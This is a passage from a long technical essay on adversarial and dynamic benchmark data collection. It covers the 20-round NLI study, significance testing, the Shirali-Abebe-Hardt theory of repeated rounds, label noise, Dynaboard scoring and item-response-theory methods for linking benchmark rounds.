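The figure of 78.9% follows from the paper's statement that the updated-target arm made 26% fewer errors than the standard arm:

standard error rate = 15.6 / (1 − 0.26) = 21.1%

The updated-target arm's lead of 5.5 points closes a little over a third of the gap between the standard arm and human accuracy.

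The results favored standard data after four rounds, with 2,200 examples per arm, but favored adversarial data after all 20. The human-written benchmarks in the earlier sections ran for only two to four rounds, but four rounds is not a general threshold. The first round of Adversarial NLI had 16,946 training examples, more than all 20 rounds of one arm here, and spread them over far more passages. The number of examples per passage may matter more than the number of rounds.

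ALBERT gained 2.7 points from standard to updated-target data, about half as much as the main model. Using a fixed target accounted for 1.5 of those points, and updating the target added the other 1.2.

### Testing the gap with McNemar's test

Wallace and colleagues compared the arms with McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. The published accuracies are enough to put a lower limit on the result for the main model. On 979 items, the standard arm made about 207 errors and the updated-target arm about 153, a net difference of 54. The two models can have disagreed on at most 207 + 153 = 360 items, which would happen only if they had no errors in common. Therefore

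χ² ≥ 54² / 360 = 8.1

This is well above the 3.84 needed for significance, and also above 5.73, a stricter threshold that allows for three comparisons among three arms. Shared errors would reduce the number of disagreements and make χ² larger, so the gap is significant however much the errors overlap.

ALBERT's gains are less certain. Its gain from standard to updated-target data is about 26 items, which is significant only if one version was right and the other wrong on at most 176 items. The 12-item gain from fixed-target to updated-target data would be significant only if there were at most 37 such items, which is unlikely for two models that each made about 140 to 150 errors. ALBERT's results therefore provide little evidence that updating the target helped.

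The basic formula is slightly too generous when there are few disagreements, because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule. With 25 or more disagreements, it uses a corrected version:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With fewer than 25, it uses an exact test, which calculates how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c. The choice of method affects the result for the emoji study's identity edits, which had at least 19 losses and 6 gains. For exactly those counts, the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance) is 0.009 with the basic formula, 0.016 with the corrected one and 0.015 with the exact test. For the main model's gap here, the correction lowers the minimum χ² only from 8.1 to 7.8.

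McNemar's test can't show whether other annotators or another training run would have produced the same gap. It also treats the items as independent, but each paragraph has nearly 100 items, so one arm could have gained most of its lead on two or three paragraphs.

A simple check is to count the paragraphs on which the updated-target arm leads. In a two-sided sign test, leading on nine of the ten would be significant (p = 0.02), but leading on eight would not (p = 0.11). Anyone can retrain the models and make this count, because the training data and the expert test set are on Hugging Face as *dadc-limit-nli*.

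### Why standard data might level off

Wallace and colleagues attribute the reversal to the quality of the examples. Examples from the updated-target arm were harder than standard ones, had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and contained fewer annotation artifacts, which are accidental cues that give away the label. This fits how annotators work, since an annotator with no model to fool can repeat the same easy kind of hypothesis, while one facing a retrained model has to find something new once an old trick stops working.

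The explanation is plausible, but difficulty, variety and artifacts changed together, so we cannot tell from the comparison which one raised accuracy. The design may also have exaggerated the effect of variety. Writers in the standard arm had to produce about 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph and probably began to repeat themselves. A project collecting standard data would normally move on to new paragraphs, which might have delayed or prevented the levelling off.

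*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, a later project, gives more direct evidence that variety helps. Each of its four German hate speech rounds used a different collection method. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider added 800 examples, either from a single round or from all four, to the same older training data, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows the change in accuracy on the German HateCheck from a baseline of 76.8%.

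| Source of the 800 examples | Hateful share of the source | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: free writing | 46% | +2.8 |
| Round 2: mostly translated English examples | 74% | +1.2 |
| Round 3: newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 |
| Round 4: mostly edits that flip the label | 39% | +1.3 |
| All four rounds mixed | 42% | +9.8 |

The mixture did far better than any single round with the same number of examples. Label balance might explain why rounds 2 and 3 did poorly, but rounds 1 and 4 had nearly the same balance as the mixture and still gained less than three points. But the mixture's variety came largely from changing the collection method, so the experiment supports mixing different kinds of example more than it supports retraining the target.

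Another possible reason for the crossing curves is that hard examples become more useful as data accumulates. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied this mathematically with a perceptron, a simple model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They ranked training examples by distance from the correct boundary, with the closest counting as hardest, and trained new models on only part of the data. Keeping the hardest examples gave worse results than keeping a random selection when data was scarce, but better results when it was abundant. They found the same switch in an image classifier. Hard examples help only after a model has learned the rough position of the boundary from easy ones.

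This matches the order of events in the 20-round study, but other results on adversarial data conflict with it. *Models in the Loop* found an advantage for adversarial questions with only 2,000 training examples. Kiela and colleagues note that replacing standard data with Adversarial NLI data helped most when the training set was small. The models in those studies had already learned a great deal from pretraining, so a small new dataset may not count as scarce data in Sorscher and colleagues' sense.

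### How far the result answers the question-answering study

Standard data came out ahead in the first four rounds, as it did in the randomised question-answering study. The later rounds show that adversarial data can catch up with standard data, and even overtake it, on a test that was not built to favour adversarial training. This undermines any general claim that adversarial data is worse for training.

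The expert test uses the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so it measures whether a model can handle new hypotheses about familiar passages. The question-answering study, by contrast, found its losses on outside datasets. On two established outside tests, HANS and MNLI's mismatched half, Wallace and colleagues found that models from all three arms scored about the same. Twenty adversarial rounds therefore neither visibly hurt nor visibly improved performance on those tests compared with standard data. The question-answering models lost most on biomedical questions and quiz clues, which differ much more from their training data than MNLI does from the inference models' training data.

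*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which progress can stall after three rounds, and cites both studies as evidence that adversarial collection does not necessarily improve performance or robustness. That description fits the early rounds and the two outside tests, but not the final scores on the expert test.

The 20-round study also does not test a mixture of adversarial and standard data, the option developers are most likely to choose. A fourth arm with 5,500 examples of each kind might have kept standard data's early lead and still benefited from the later adversarial rounds.

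### Later studies with several rounds

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at this length with human writers and a standard-data control. The closest successor, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), ran only three rounds of attacks on a classifier trained to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. The attacks used human writers, automatic paraphrases and then writers with an editing tool. Every version trained on 166,210 examples, because the team removed one ordinary example for each adversarial one it added. By the end, adversarial examples made up 11% of the data.

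Attackers with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. The fixed test set contained 100,033 ordinary continuations, of which 2,447 were injurious. The four successive versions of the classifier missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of these. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not hurt performance on ordinary text. The miss counts alone only weakly support this, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

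The false alarms are more informative because there are so many of them. The original classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of the harmless continuations, and the versions after rounds one, two and three rejected 27.0%, 27.8% and 24.5%. The standard error of a difference between two versions is only about 0.2 points, so the classifier got worse after the first two rounds and recovered after the third. The final version had a slightly more lenient cut-off than the original, which may account for some of the recovery. As in the 20-round study, stopping earlier would have shown a loss.

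The German hate speech project also tracked scores on its older datasets, which came from social media and news comments. These scores dropped slightly when round 2 was added to the training data. Nearly three-quarters of that round was hateful, so a shift in the balance of labels is a likely cause, but the project had no comparison model trained on extra standard data to test this.

More recent work uses models instead of human writers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training a chat model against an attacker that kept learning made it safer than training against a fixed attacker, and also raised its score on AlpacaEval-2, a fixed test of instruction following. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model over ten automated rounds to block rule-breaking actions by AI agents. They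 found that updating the attacks reduced successful attacks on familiar kinds of scenario from 10.8% to 8.2%, but the smaller reduction on unfamiliar kinds could have been due to chance.

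## A mathematical model of repeated adversarial rounds

No study with human writers appears to have run for more than 20 rounds, so experiments can't show what would happen if collection continued. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt proved that three rounds can greatly reduce error, but that in the worst case further rounds add little, even if all the old data stays in the training set.

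### The setup

The theory assumes a fixed target distribution, which specifies how often each item of interest occurs. A classifier's error is the share of this distribution that it labels incorrectly. The distribution serves as an ideal fixed external test set, with unlimited items and no sampling error, so results from different rounds are directly comparable. Each item has one of two labels, and the developers' family of possible classifiers includes one that labels every item correctly.

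Collection begins with a starting distribution, which represents standard data. Each round then has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier whose error on the current training mix is within ε of the lowest possible. Since a perfect classifier exists, its error on the mix is at most ε.
2. Annotators return exactly the items in the target distribution that the classifier gets wrong, in their natural proportions.
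3. Organisers make the next training mix from equal parts of the starting data and the errors of each classifier so far.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each item and the majority decides.

Developers can reach an error of ε on the starting data without any adversarial rounds. The aim is to get well below ε, because the remaining errors may include items that matter a great deal in use. Progress can be measured only on the target distribution, not on the training mix, because every classifier by assumption gets at least 1 − ε of its own mix right.

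### With a perfect learner, three rounds are enough

A perfect learner has ε = 0 and makes no errors on its training mix. The proof for this case is short:

1. The first classifier makes some errors on the target distribution, and annotators return all of them.
2. The second classifier trains on those errors and gets them all right, so its own errors must be on other items.
3. The third classifier trains on the errors of both earlier ones and gets them all right. No two of the three classifiers now share an error.
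4. A vote of three is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong. There are no such items, so the vote is always right.

In the earlier hypothetical example with 1,000 question types, model B failed 40 of the 200 items that model A had failed. A perfect learner trained on those 200 items would have failed none of them.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the newest classifier can still be poor. Each classifier's errors are on new items, so at most 20 classifiers in a run can have an error rate above 5%, but the newest may be one of them. Under Shirali, Abebe and Hardt's bound, a developer who picks one classifier at random needs 200 rounds to be 90% sure that its error rate is at most 5%.

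### With an imperfect learner, errors can overlap

Suppose ε is 0.1, so each classifier may misclassify up to 10% of its training mix, and assume for now that the starting and target distributions are the same. The first classifier can then have an error rate of 10%. The second trains on a mix that is half starting data and half the first classifier's errors. If all its permitted errors fall in the second half, it repeats 20% of the first classifier's errors. The third classifier's mix has three equal parts, so it can misclassify up to 30% of any one part.

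The vote is wrong only where two classifiers are both wrong, so its error is at most the sum of three overlaps:

first and second: ε × 2ε = 2ε²

first and third: ε × 3ε = 3ε²

second and third: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

total: 11ε²

This error is "of the order of ε²", meaning at most a constant multiple of ε². When ε is 1%, the vote's error is at most 0.11%, about a ninth of a single classifier's.

With ε at 10%, however, the formula gives 11%, which is worse than the first classifier alone. This limit is too high because the proof counts each classifier's allowance for errors more than once. For example, the second classifier can reach 20% error on the starting data only if it repeats none of the first classifier's errors. Counting each allowance once lowers the limit from 11ε² to 6ε², or 6% here, so three rounds do guarantee some improvement.

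### The worst case for longer runs

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt also proved that no number of further rounds can guarantee an error below ε²/8. This holds no matter how the organisers weight the rounds in the mix or the classifiers in the vote. If ε is 0.1, the lower limit is 0.125%.

The proof uses a run that follows all the rules but never gets below the floor. For ε = 0.1, the target distribution can be 800 equally common items. Each of the first 20 classifiers fails 20 of them: one item that every classifier fails, and 19 that no other classifier fails. The shared item is one-twentieth of each classifier's errors, so it never makes up more than 5% of the training mix. The next classifier can fail it again and stay within its 10% allowance.

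After that, old classifiers can return. The 21st can be an exact copy of the first:

| Part of the 21st classifier's training mix | Share of mix | Share of that part it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Errors of the first classifier | 4.8% | 100% |
| Errors of classifiers 2 to 20 | 90.5% | 5% |

Its total error on the mix is 0.1% + 4.8% + 4.5% = 9.4%, which is still allowed. The run can continue like this forever. Every classifier misclassifies the shared item, so any vote among them does too, and the error stays at 1/800, or 0.125%.

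The 0.125% floor for longer runs is low, though. Each classifier in this example has an error of 2.5% on the target distribution, so even the worst-case vote makes only a twentieth as many errors as any of its members. The floor is also far below the 6% that three rounds guarantee. Both are of the order of ε², but the theorem doesn't rule out steady improvement from 6% to 0.125%.

### How a model can forget data that it still trains on

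The 21st classifier misclassifies every item that annotators collected in the first round, even though its training mix includes all of them. This forgetting happens under cumulative training because each round's share of the mix shrinks as rounds accumulate. A classifier with an error rate of ε on the whole mix can misclassify up to ε/w of a part with weight w. The tenth classifier's mix has ten equal parts, so with ε = 0.1 the classifier could get one part completely wrong if it got all the others right.

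The forgotten part could be the starting data. In principle, accuracy on a fixed test set of standard items could then fall from 90% to zero while the classifier still met its target on the mix. Upsampling the standard data limits this risk. If standard data always makes up half the mix, the error on it can't exceed 20%. But no weighting of the rounds removes the ε²/8 floor.

The theorem shows that forgetting is possible under these rules, but whether real models forget in this way depends partly on how much they can learn. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) presents the view that a large enough model should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. Such a model is close to the perfect learner. In a toy experiment described in the paper, training a model on examples of old tasks that it had generated itself eliminated forgetting. However, *Provable Effects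 of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which training on all past data does not always prevent forgetting. The two findings are compatible because one successful experiment doesn't show that forgetting can always be prevented this way.

### When the starting data is unrepresentative

Standard data may differ from the items that matter, so the general theorem includes a distance d between the starting and target distributions. Each pair of classifiers in the family has a disagreement rate under each distribution, and d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. For example, if two classifiers disagree on 2% of the starting distribution but 12% of the target distribution, d is at least 0.10.

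The distance limits how much worse a classifier can do on the target distribution than on the starting data. After three rounds, the vote's error is at most

11ε² + 8εd

With ε at 1% and d at 20%, this gives 0.11% + 1.6% = 1.7%. A single classifier trained on the starting data could have 21% error on the target distribution, so adversarial rounds are especially valuable when the starting data matches the target poorly. The benefit depends on annotators searching the whole target distribution for errors. In the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, for example, every passage came from Wikipedia, so annotators could not expose errors on other kinds of passage until round 3.

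### Label noise builds up

In the model so far, every label is correct. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt also considered a target distribution in which a share δ of the items have random labels. No classifier can be expected to get more than half of these items right, so they keep appearing among the errors.

Suppose 5% of labels are random and ε is 1%. The first classifier fails half of the randomly labelled items, which is 2.5% of the distribution, and at most another 1% that have correct labels. At least 2.5/3.5 = 71% of its "errors" are therefore noise. The next training mix is half starting data, with 5% noise, and half errors, with 71% noise:

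0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 71% = 38%

One round raises the share of noise in the mix from 5% to at least 38%. The theorem applies only when δ is larger than ε, so the problem is worst for good learners, which make few real errors to dilute the noise. Classifiers trained on such a mix may do unexpectedly badly on the correctly labelled items.

Nie and colleagues' figures for Adversarial NLI show a similar pattern before the examples are checked. Every column of the table except the last gives percentages of all the examples that annotators wrote.

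| Round | Seemed to fool the model | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Unconfirmed share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 11.4 | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 51% |

Confirmed errors fell by more than half after the first round, while unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. Doubtful labels therefore became a larger share of apparent errors as the target model improved, which the theory predicts. An unconfirmed label isn't always wrong, since people can reasonably disagree about an inference. But checking matters more as models get better. Without it, about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3 would have had doubtful labels.

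Selecting difficult items only once can cause the same problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult academic questions and rejected any that language models answered correctly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, eight models scored an average of 30 to 40 points higher after the revisions.

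Many of the models' apparent failures were therefore faults in the test. The audit had no comparison set of questions chosen without regard to models' answers, so it can't show how many of the faults came from selecting questions by those answers. Models also helped with the checking, which may have favoured revisions that match the answers models tend to give.

### A two-level design

The floor of ε²/8 applies to a single chain of rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt found that a more complicated design can do better. Developers first run three rounds and combine the classifiers into a vote. Annotators then look for errors in that vote, and the organisers add those errors to the starting data for a second set of three rounds. A third set starts from data that includes the errors of both earlier votes. The final answer is the majority of the three votes.

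The 800-item example shows why this helps. The vote of the first three classifiers is wrong only on the shared item, so that item alone makes up half of the next training mix. The next classifier has to learn it, because failing it would mean an error of at least 50%, and only 10% is allowed. In the single chain, annotators saw only the newest classifier's errors, and the shared item never stood out among them.

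If the starting and target distributions match, the final error is at most 543ε³, and in the worst case it is at least ε³/2. The error would be of order ε⁴ if each level squared the error of the level below. The first vote has an error of order ε², but the second vote can repeat a fraction of up to 9ε of those errors, which makes the final error of order ε³.

| ε | Three rounds (11ε²) | Two levels (543ε³) |
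|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 54% |
| 2% | 0.44% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.000054% |

By these formulas, the two-level design gives a better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. At 1% it halves the limit, but needs nine rounds of training instead of three. The sets of rounds also have to run one after another, because separate groups of annotators might find the same weaknesses.

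Shirali, Abebe and Hardt also considered boosting, an established method that builds one increasingly complex classifier by giving more weight to the items it still gets wrong. In theory, boosting can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. With ε at 0.1, the upper bound on the error after t steps is e^(−0.32t), which is 4% after 10 steps and 0.17% after 20. But developers would need to sample from the target distribution and calculate a weight for every possible item in it, which they can't do for data as varied as language.

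### Simulations on images and text

A worst case might be too contrived to occur in practice, so Shirali, Abebe and Hardt simulated the single chain on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and on a random sample of 50,000 items from SNLI.

The simulation began with a classifier trained on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SNLI. Only the items it labelled correctly were kept, and these served as both the starting and the target distribution, so a perfect score was possible. A sequence of new classifiers of the same design was then trained, each time with more weight on the items that earlier ones had misclassified. The annotators were simulated and found every error. The procedure was run 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting points.

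The vote's average error did not reach zero on either dataset, however long the runs continued. Each run was also scored on how closely it resembled the paper's worst case. The score measured how many of the items that both classifiers in an early pair failed were also failed by the vote. On CIFAR-10, the score after four rounds correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds, and on SNLI, the score after six rounds correlated at 0.68 with the final error. Persistent shared errors therefore occur in practice and are associated with worse results, but they account for only about a fifth of the variation between runs on CIFAR-10 and under half on SNLI.

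Their conclusion that good CIFAR-10 runs stay good and bad runs stay bad is less convincing. They infer it from the spread of results between runs, which stayed about the same from round to round, but the spread could also stay constant if the runs kept changing places. Their own figures suggest that the runs did change places a good deal, since the vote's error after four rounds had a correlation of only 0.18 with its error after 25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

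The classifiers were also very small. The image model had about 40,000 parameters and correctly classified 73% of CIFAR-10's training images before the filtering, and the text model had 120,000 and correctly classified 68% of its training items. Larger pretrained models might come much closer to zero error. The simulations lacked a control in which the same number of classifiers trained on unchanged data and then voted, so the results don't show how much the adversarial rounds helped or hurt.

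### Why 20 rounds of improvement are compatible with the limit

The model in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* kept improving well after round 3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which proves that a bad run exists for any number of rounds but doesn't establish how common such runs are. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt say that other runs could reach an arbitrarily small error. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a later summary of the group's research, likewise describes the result as proof only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

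The error rates in the experiment were also far above the floor. The best model had a 15.6% error on the expert test. If ε were that large, the floor of ε²/8 would be only 0.3%, well below the 6.8% error of the people who took the same test.

The theory and the experiment also differ in the amount of data. The theory uses whole distributions, so developers have unlimited data from the first round and ε stays fixed. In the experiment, each round added at most 550 examples, and a model usually learns better from more examples. Later rounds could therefore lower ε, and halving ε cuts the floor to a quarter. Switching to a stronger type of model, such as the move from BERT to RoBERTa in Adversarial NLI, could also lower ε.

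The experiment also differs from the theory in that it evaluated a single model retrained on all the data, while the theorems concern a vote of all the classifiers. Developers normally release a single retrained model, and the three-round guarantee gives little assurance about one. With ε at 0.1, the vote's error is at most 6%, but the third classifier's error could be as high as 30%.

Real annotators also differ from the theoretical ones. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt argue that assuming ideal annotators makes their negative results stronger, since real ones will miss errors. That is true of annotators who only do worse than the ideal, but a person who noticed the same failure in round after round could write dozens of variations on it, until it made up more than 10% of the training mix and the next model had to learn it. Theoretical annotators can't do this, because they always return errors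 in their natural proportions.

The 20-round experiment ended when scores on its validation data began to level off. Error was still far above the theoretical floor, so the leveling off was more likely caused by ordinary diminishing returns than by the limit in the theorem.

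## Putting changing rounds on a common scale

In the theory of repeated rounds, every classifier is scored on one fixed distribution of items, so results from any two rounds can be compared directly. Real projects have only finite test sets, and those change. Researchers can still compare models by keeping every model runnable and testing each one on every test set. Where that is impossible, they can link the test sets statistically.

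### Running every model on every test

When a dynamic benchmark adds a round, older models have no score on it until someone runs them on the new items. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload the model itself instead of its answers. A short program passes each test item to the model and returns its prediction. The platform runs the model on all the datasets for a task, and can run it again whenever someone adds a dataset or a new way of scoring. The platform tests every model on the same items and the same virtual hardware, and developers can't submit a different version for each test. Facebook AI's launch announcement, *Dynaboard* (2021), adds that this avoids differences caused by bugs in evaluation code or inconsistent filtering of test data.

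Dynaboard covered four tasks at launch. Only some of the datasets counted towards the ranking.

| Task | Counted in the ranking | Also run, but not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference | SNLI, MNLI, Adversarial NLI rounds 1 to 3 | HANS, stress tests, a gender-bias test |
| Question answering | SQuAD, adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* | 12 sets from a shared task |
| Sentiment | SST-3, DynaSent | Yelp and Amazon reviews |
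| Hate speech | The adversarial text rounds | HateCheck |

The last column includes several of the most useful outside checks. For example, DynaSent's Model 1 lost points on Yelp and Amazon reviews, but such a loss would not lower a model's place in the sentiment ranking. The hate speech ranking used no tests from outside the rounds. Anyone using the platform to check for forgetting therefore needed to look at the separate scores as well as the ranking.

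### A combined score that moves

Dynaboard ranks models by a "Dynascore", which combines performance (usually F1) with speed, memory saved, fairness and robustness. Fairness here means the share of predictions that stay the same after a program swaps names or gendered words, and robustness the share that stay the same after it adds typing errors or makes similar changes.

These measures have different units, so Ma and colleagues convert them all into points of performance. They sort the models by performance and, for each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. If it is 0.5 GB of memory per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The score is then

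Dynascore = Σ weight × measure / exchange rate

By default, performance has a weight of one half and each of the other four has a weight of one eighth. Users can change the weights. For sentiment, FastText, a simple and very fast model, came last under the default weights but rose to third when speed and memory counted for more.

The exchange rates depend on which models are on the leaderboard, which makes the Dynascore a poor scale for tracking progress. On language inference, the model T5 used 8.4 GB more memory than ALBERT and scored 0.13 points lower, a ratio of 65 GB per point. The other five ratios were all below 3. That pair raises the average to about 12 GB per point, and without T5 it would be about 1. Recalculating every exchange rate without T5 raises the score of DeBERTa, the leading model, from about 39 to about 41, although DeBERTa is unchanged. Its lead over RoBERTa shrinks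 from 0.2 points to less than 0.1.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score changes as people add models, and advise reporting it with the weights and the other models' scores. The accuracy or F1 on each dataset is safer for comparisons over time.

### When a model disappears or has seen the test

This remedy works only while the models remain available. A model that its owner has withdrawn can't be tested on new rounds, and the missing scores can distort averages. Suppose an old model scored 70% and 60% on the first two rounds before it was withdrawn, and a newer one scored 74%, 64% and 45% on the first three. The newer model did better on both shared rounds, but its average is 61% against the old model's 65%. A fair comparison uses only the rounds that both models took.

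Anyone could store the academic models of the Dynaboard era as files, but today's leading models mostly run on their developers' computers, and access can end without warning. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* includes an announcement that customers could not use Claude Fable 5 and a later one that access had been restored. Fable 5.2 also passes some queries to less capable models, as Fable 5 did.

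If a new model was trained on an old test, its score partly reflects memory, and running the model does not reveal what its developer trained it on. One check is to write fresh items using the same instructions as the old ones. If the new model's lead over an older model largely disappears on the fresh items, memorisation is a likely cause.

Testers can also keep items secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a widely used index of model ability, says that tests with private items or answers make up 60% of the index's latest version. When it revised its test of factual knowledge, it dropped the 600 questions it had published.

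Running all models on all rounds doesn't remove the bias of adversarial selection, even with every model available and no leaks, because a target model tends to score below other models on its own round. It also doesn't show how much harder one round is than another.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, deals with that last problem by estimating the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives a model with ability θ the following chance of getting an item with difficulty β right:

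P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty, measured in units called logits. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when the model is one logit above the item, 88% when it is two above, and 27% when it is one below.

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all of these chances unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Researchers who analyse two rounds separately will usually get different zero points. An ability of 1.0 in one round may therefore be higher or lower than 1.0 in the other.

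Anchor items, which appear in both rounds, show how far apart the zero points are. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The items have not changed, so the difference comes from the scales:

shift = 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5

Researchers add 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale, so a new model's ability of 1.0 becomes 1.5. Its predicted chance of answering an average anchor correctly stays at 79%, because 1.0 − (−0.3) and 1.5 − 0.2 both equal 1.3. Without the correction, an old model with an ability of 1.2 would seem to be ahead of the new one, when it is 0.3 logits behind.

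Working in logits also avoids impossible scores. GPT-4's score rose eight points on the corrected office-task benchmark, and adding eight points to a score of 95% would give 103%. In logits the rise is 0.32, which would raise a score of 95% to about 96% if the items are all about equally difficult.

### How good does a link have to be?

The precision of a link between rounds depends on how many anchors it has and how much their shifts vary. If ten anchors have individual shifts with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, their average shift has a standard error of 0.4/√10, or about 0.13. These errors build up if only neighbouring rounds share anchors. For independent links, the standard error grows with the square root of their number, so a comparison of the first round with the twentieth, which requires 19 links, would have a standard error of about 0.55 logits. Keeping some of the same anchors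 in every round helps limit this error.

Leaked anchors are more dangerous because they bias results in one direction. If new models have memorised one of the ten anchors, making it look two logits easier, the average anchor difficulty on the new scale falls by 0.2 logits. The calculated shift and every new model's estimated ability are then 0.2 logits too high. Comparing the shifts anchor by anchor would expose the leak, because the leaked anchor's shift would be about two logits larger than the other nine.

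Adversarial rounds normally share no items, so organisers have to add anchors to link them. A fixed external test set can serve as an anchor if every model takes it, but it gives little information if all the models get nearly everything right.

Scores from models run on both tests can also link the two scales, as long as there are enough models. Artificial Analysis reports that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the revised version of its knowledge test, but the median drop was only 0.6 points. A few models must have dropped much further than the rest. Adding 2 points to every new score would over-correct most models and under-correct those few. Someone linking the tests with only one or two models could easily have missed this difference.

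### Fluid Benchmarking

Once researchers know the difficulty of each item, two models no longer need to answer the same ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to choose different items for each model. Their formula adds a second property of each item, its discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

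They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six established benchmarks from the published results of 102 language models. To test a new model, the program keeps a running estimate of its ability and always picks the unused item that would add the most information. For one item, that information is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. At a 95% chance, it provides about 0.05 units, so it takes about five such items to provide the same information. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it provides at a 50% chance.

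Fluid Benchmarking keeps matching items to the model being tested, so strong and weak models can both end up getting about half of their items right. Raw accuracy is then almost uninformative. Raw scores from an adversarial round are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the round also adjusts its items to the model. But Fluid Benchmarking starts with items of known difficulty, so it can convert the answers into an estimate of the model's ability.

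Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six models. They measured how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much the results varied from one checkpoint to the next. Lower is better for both. Each row below compares Fluid Benchmarking with another method that used the same number of items.

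| Items per benchmark | Rank error, other method | Rank error, Fluid | Jumpiness, other method | Jumpiness, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| 460 | 15.9 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,848 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 4.8 |

The results became much steadier in every case. Rank error fell substantially compared with some methods but negligibly compared with the 143-item method, which also uses item response theory. This fits the analysis by Hofmann and colleagues, who attribute the better predictions to the ability scale and the steadier results to the choice of items.

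The method is hard to apply to changing rounds because it needs many models' answers to an item before it can use that item, and newly written items don't have those answers yet. The experiments also covered only models during pretraining and included no adversarial rounds.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that can add new items and still keep its scale. It covers four skills, each with its own scale: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and not giving in to a user who pushes a wrong answer.

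To build a scale, Wang and colleagues generate candidate items and have nine reference models answer each one 40 times. They keep an item only if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. They fit the Rasch model to all the results at once, with the nine abilities set to average zero. The remaining items are the anchors, and their difficulties stay fixed.

A new model first answers anchors that suit its estimated ability. If the model is much stronger or weaker than the reference models, few anchors will be near its limit. An automatic search then combines basic requests with features that make them harder, to find items the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models also answer these items, which gives each item a difficulty on the existing scale.

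That last step makes the system different from an adversarial round, where usually only the target's answers affect which items are chosen. In this system, the reference panel determines how hard the items are.

The panel gives the least precise answers where the system needs them most. The standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, which for the Rasch model is P × (1 − P) summed over all the attempts. With nine models, 40 attempts each and a 50% pass rate:

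SE = 1 / √(9 × 40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.11 logits

If the new item is so hard that all nine models pass only 2% of the time, the error rises to 0.38. Using many new items reduces the random part of this error, but the calculation also assumes that the Rasch curve is accurate at its far end, where the panel rarely succeeds. Adding stronger models to the panel as they appear would be better, provided they also answer the old anchors.

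### Joining whole benchmarks

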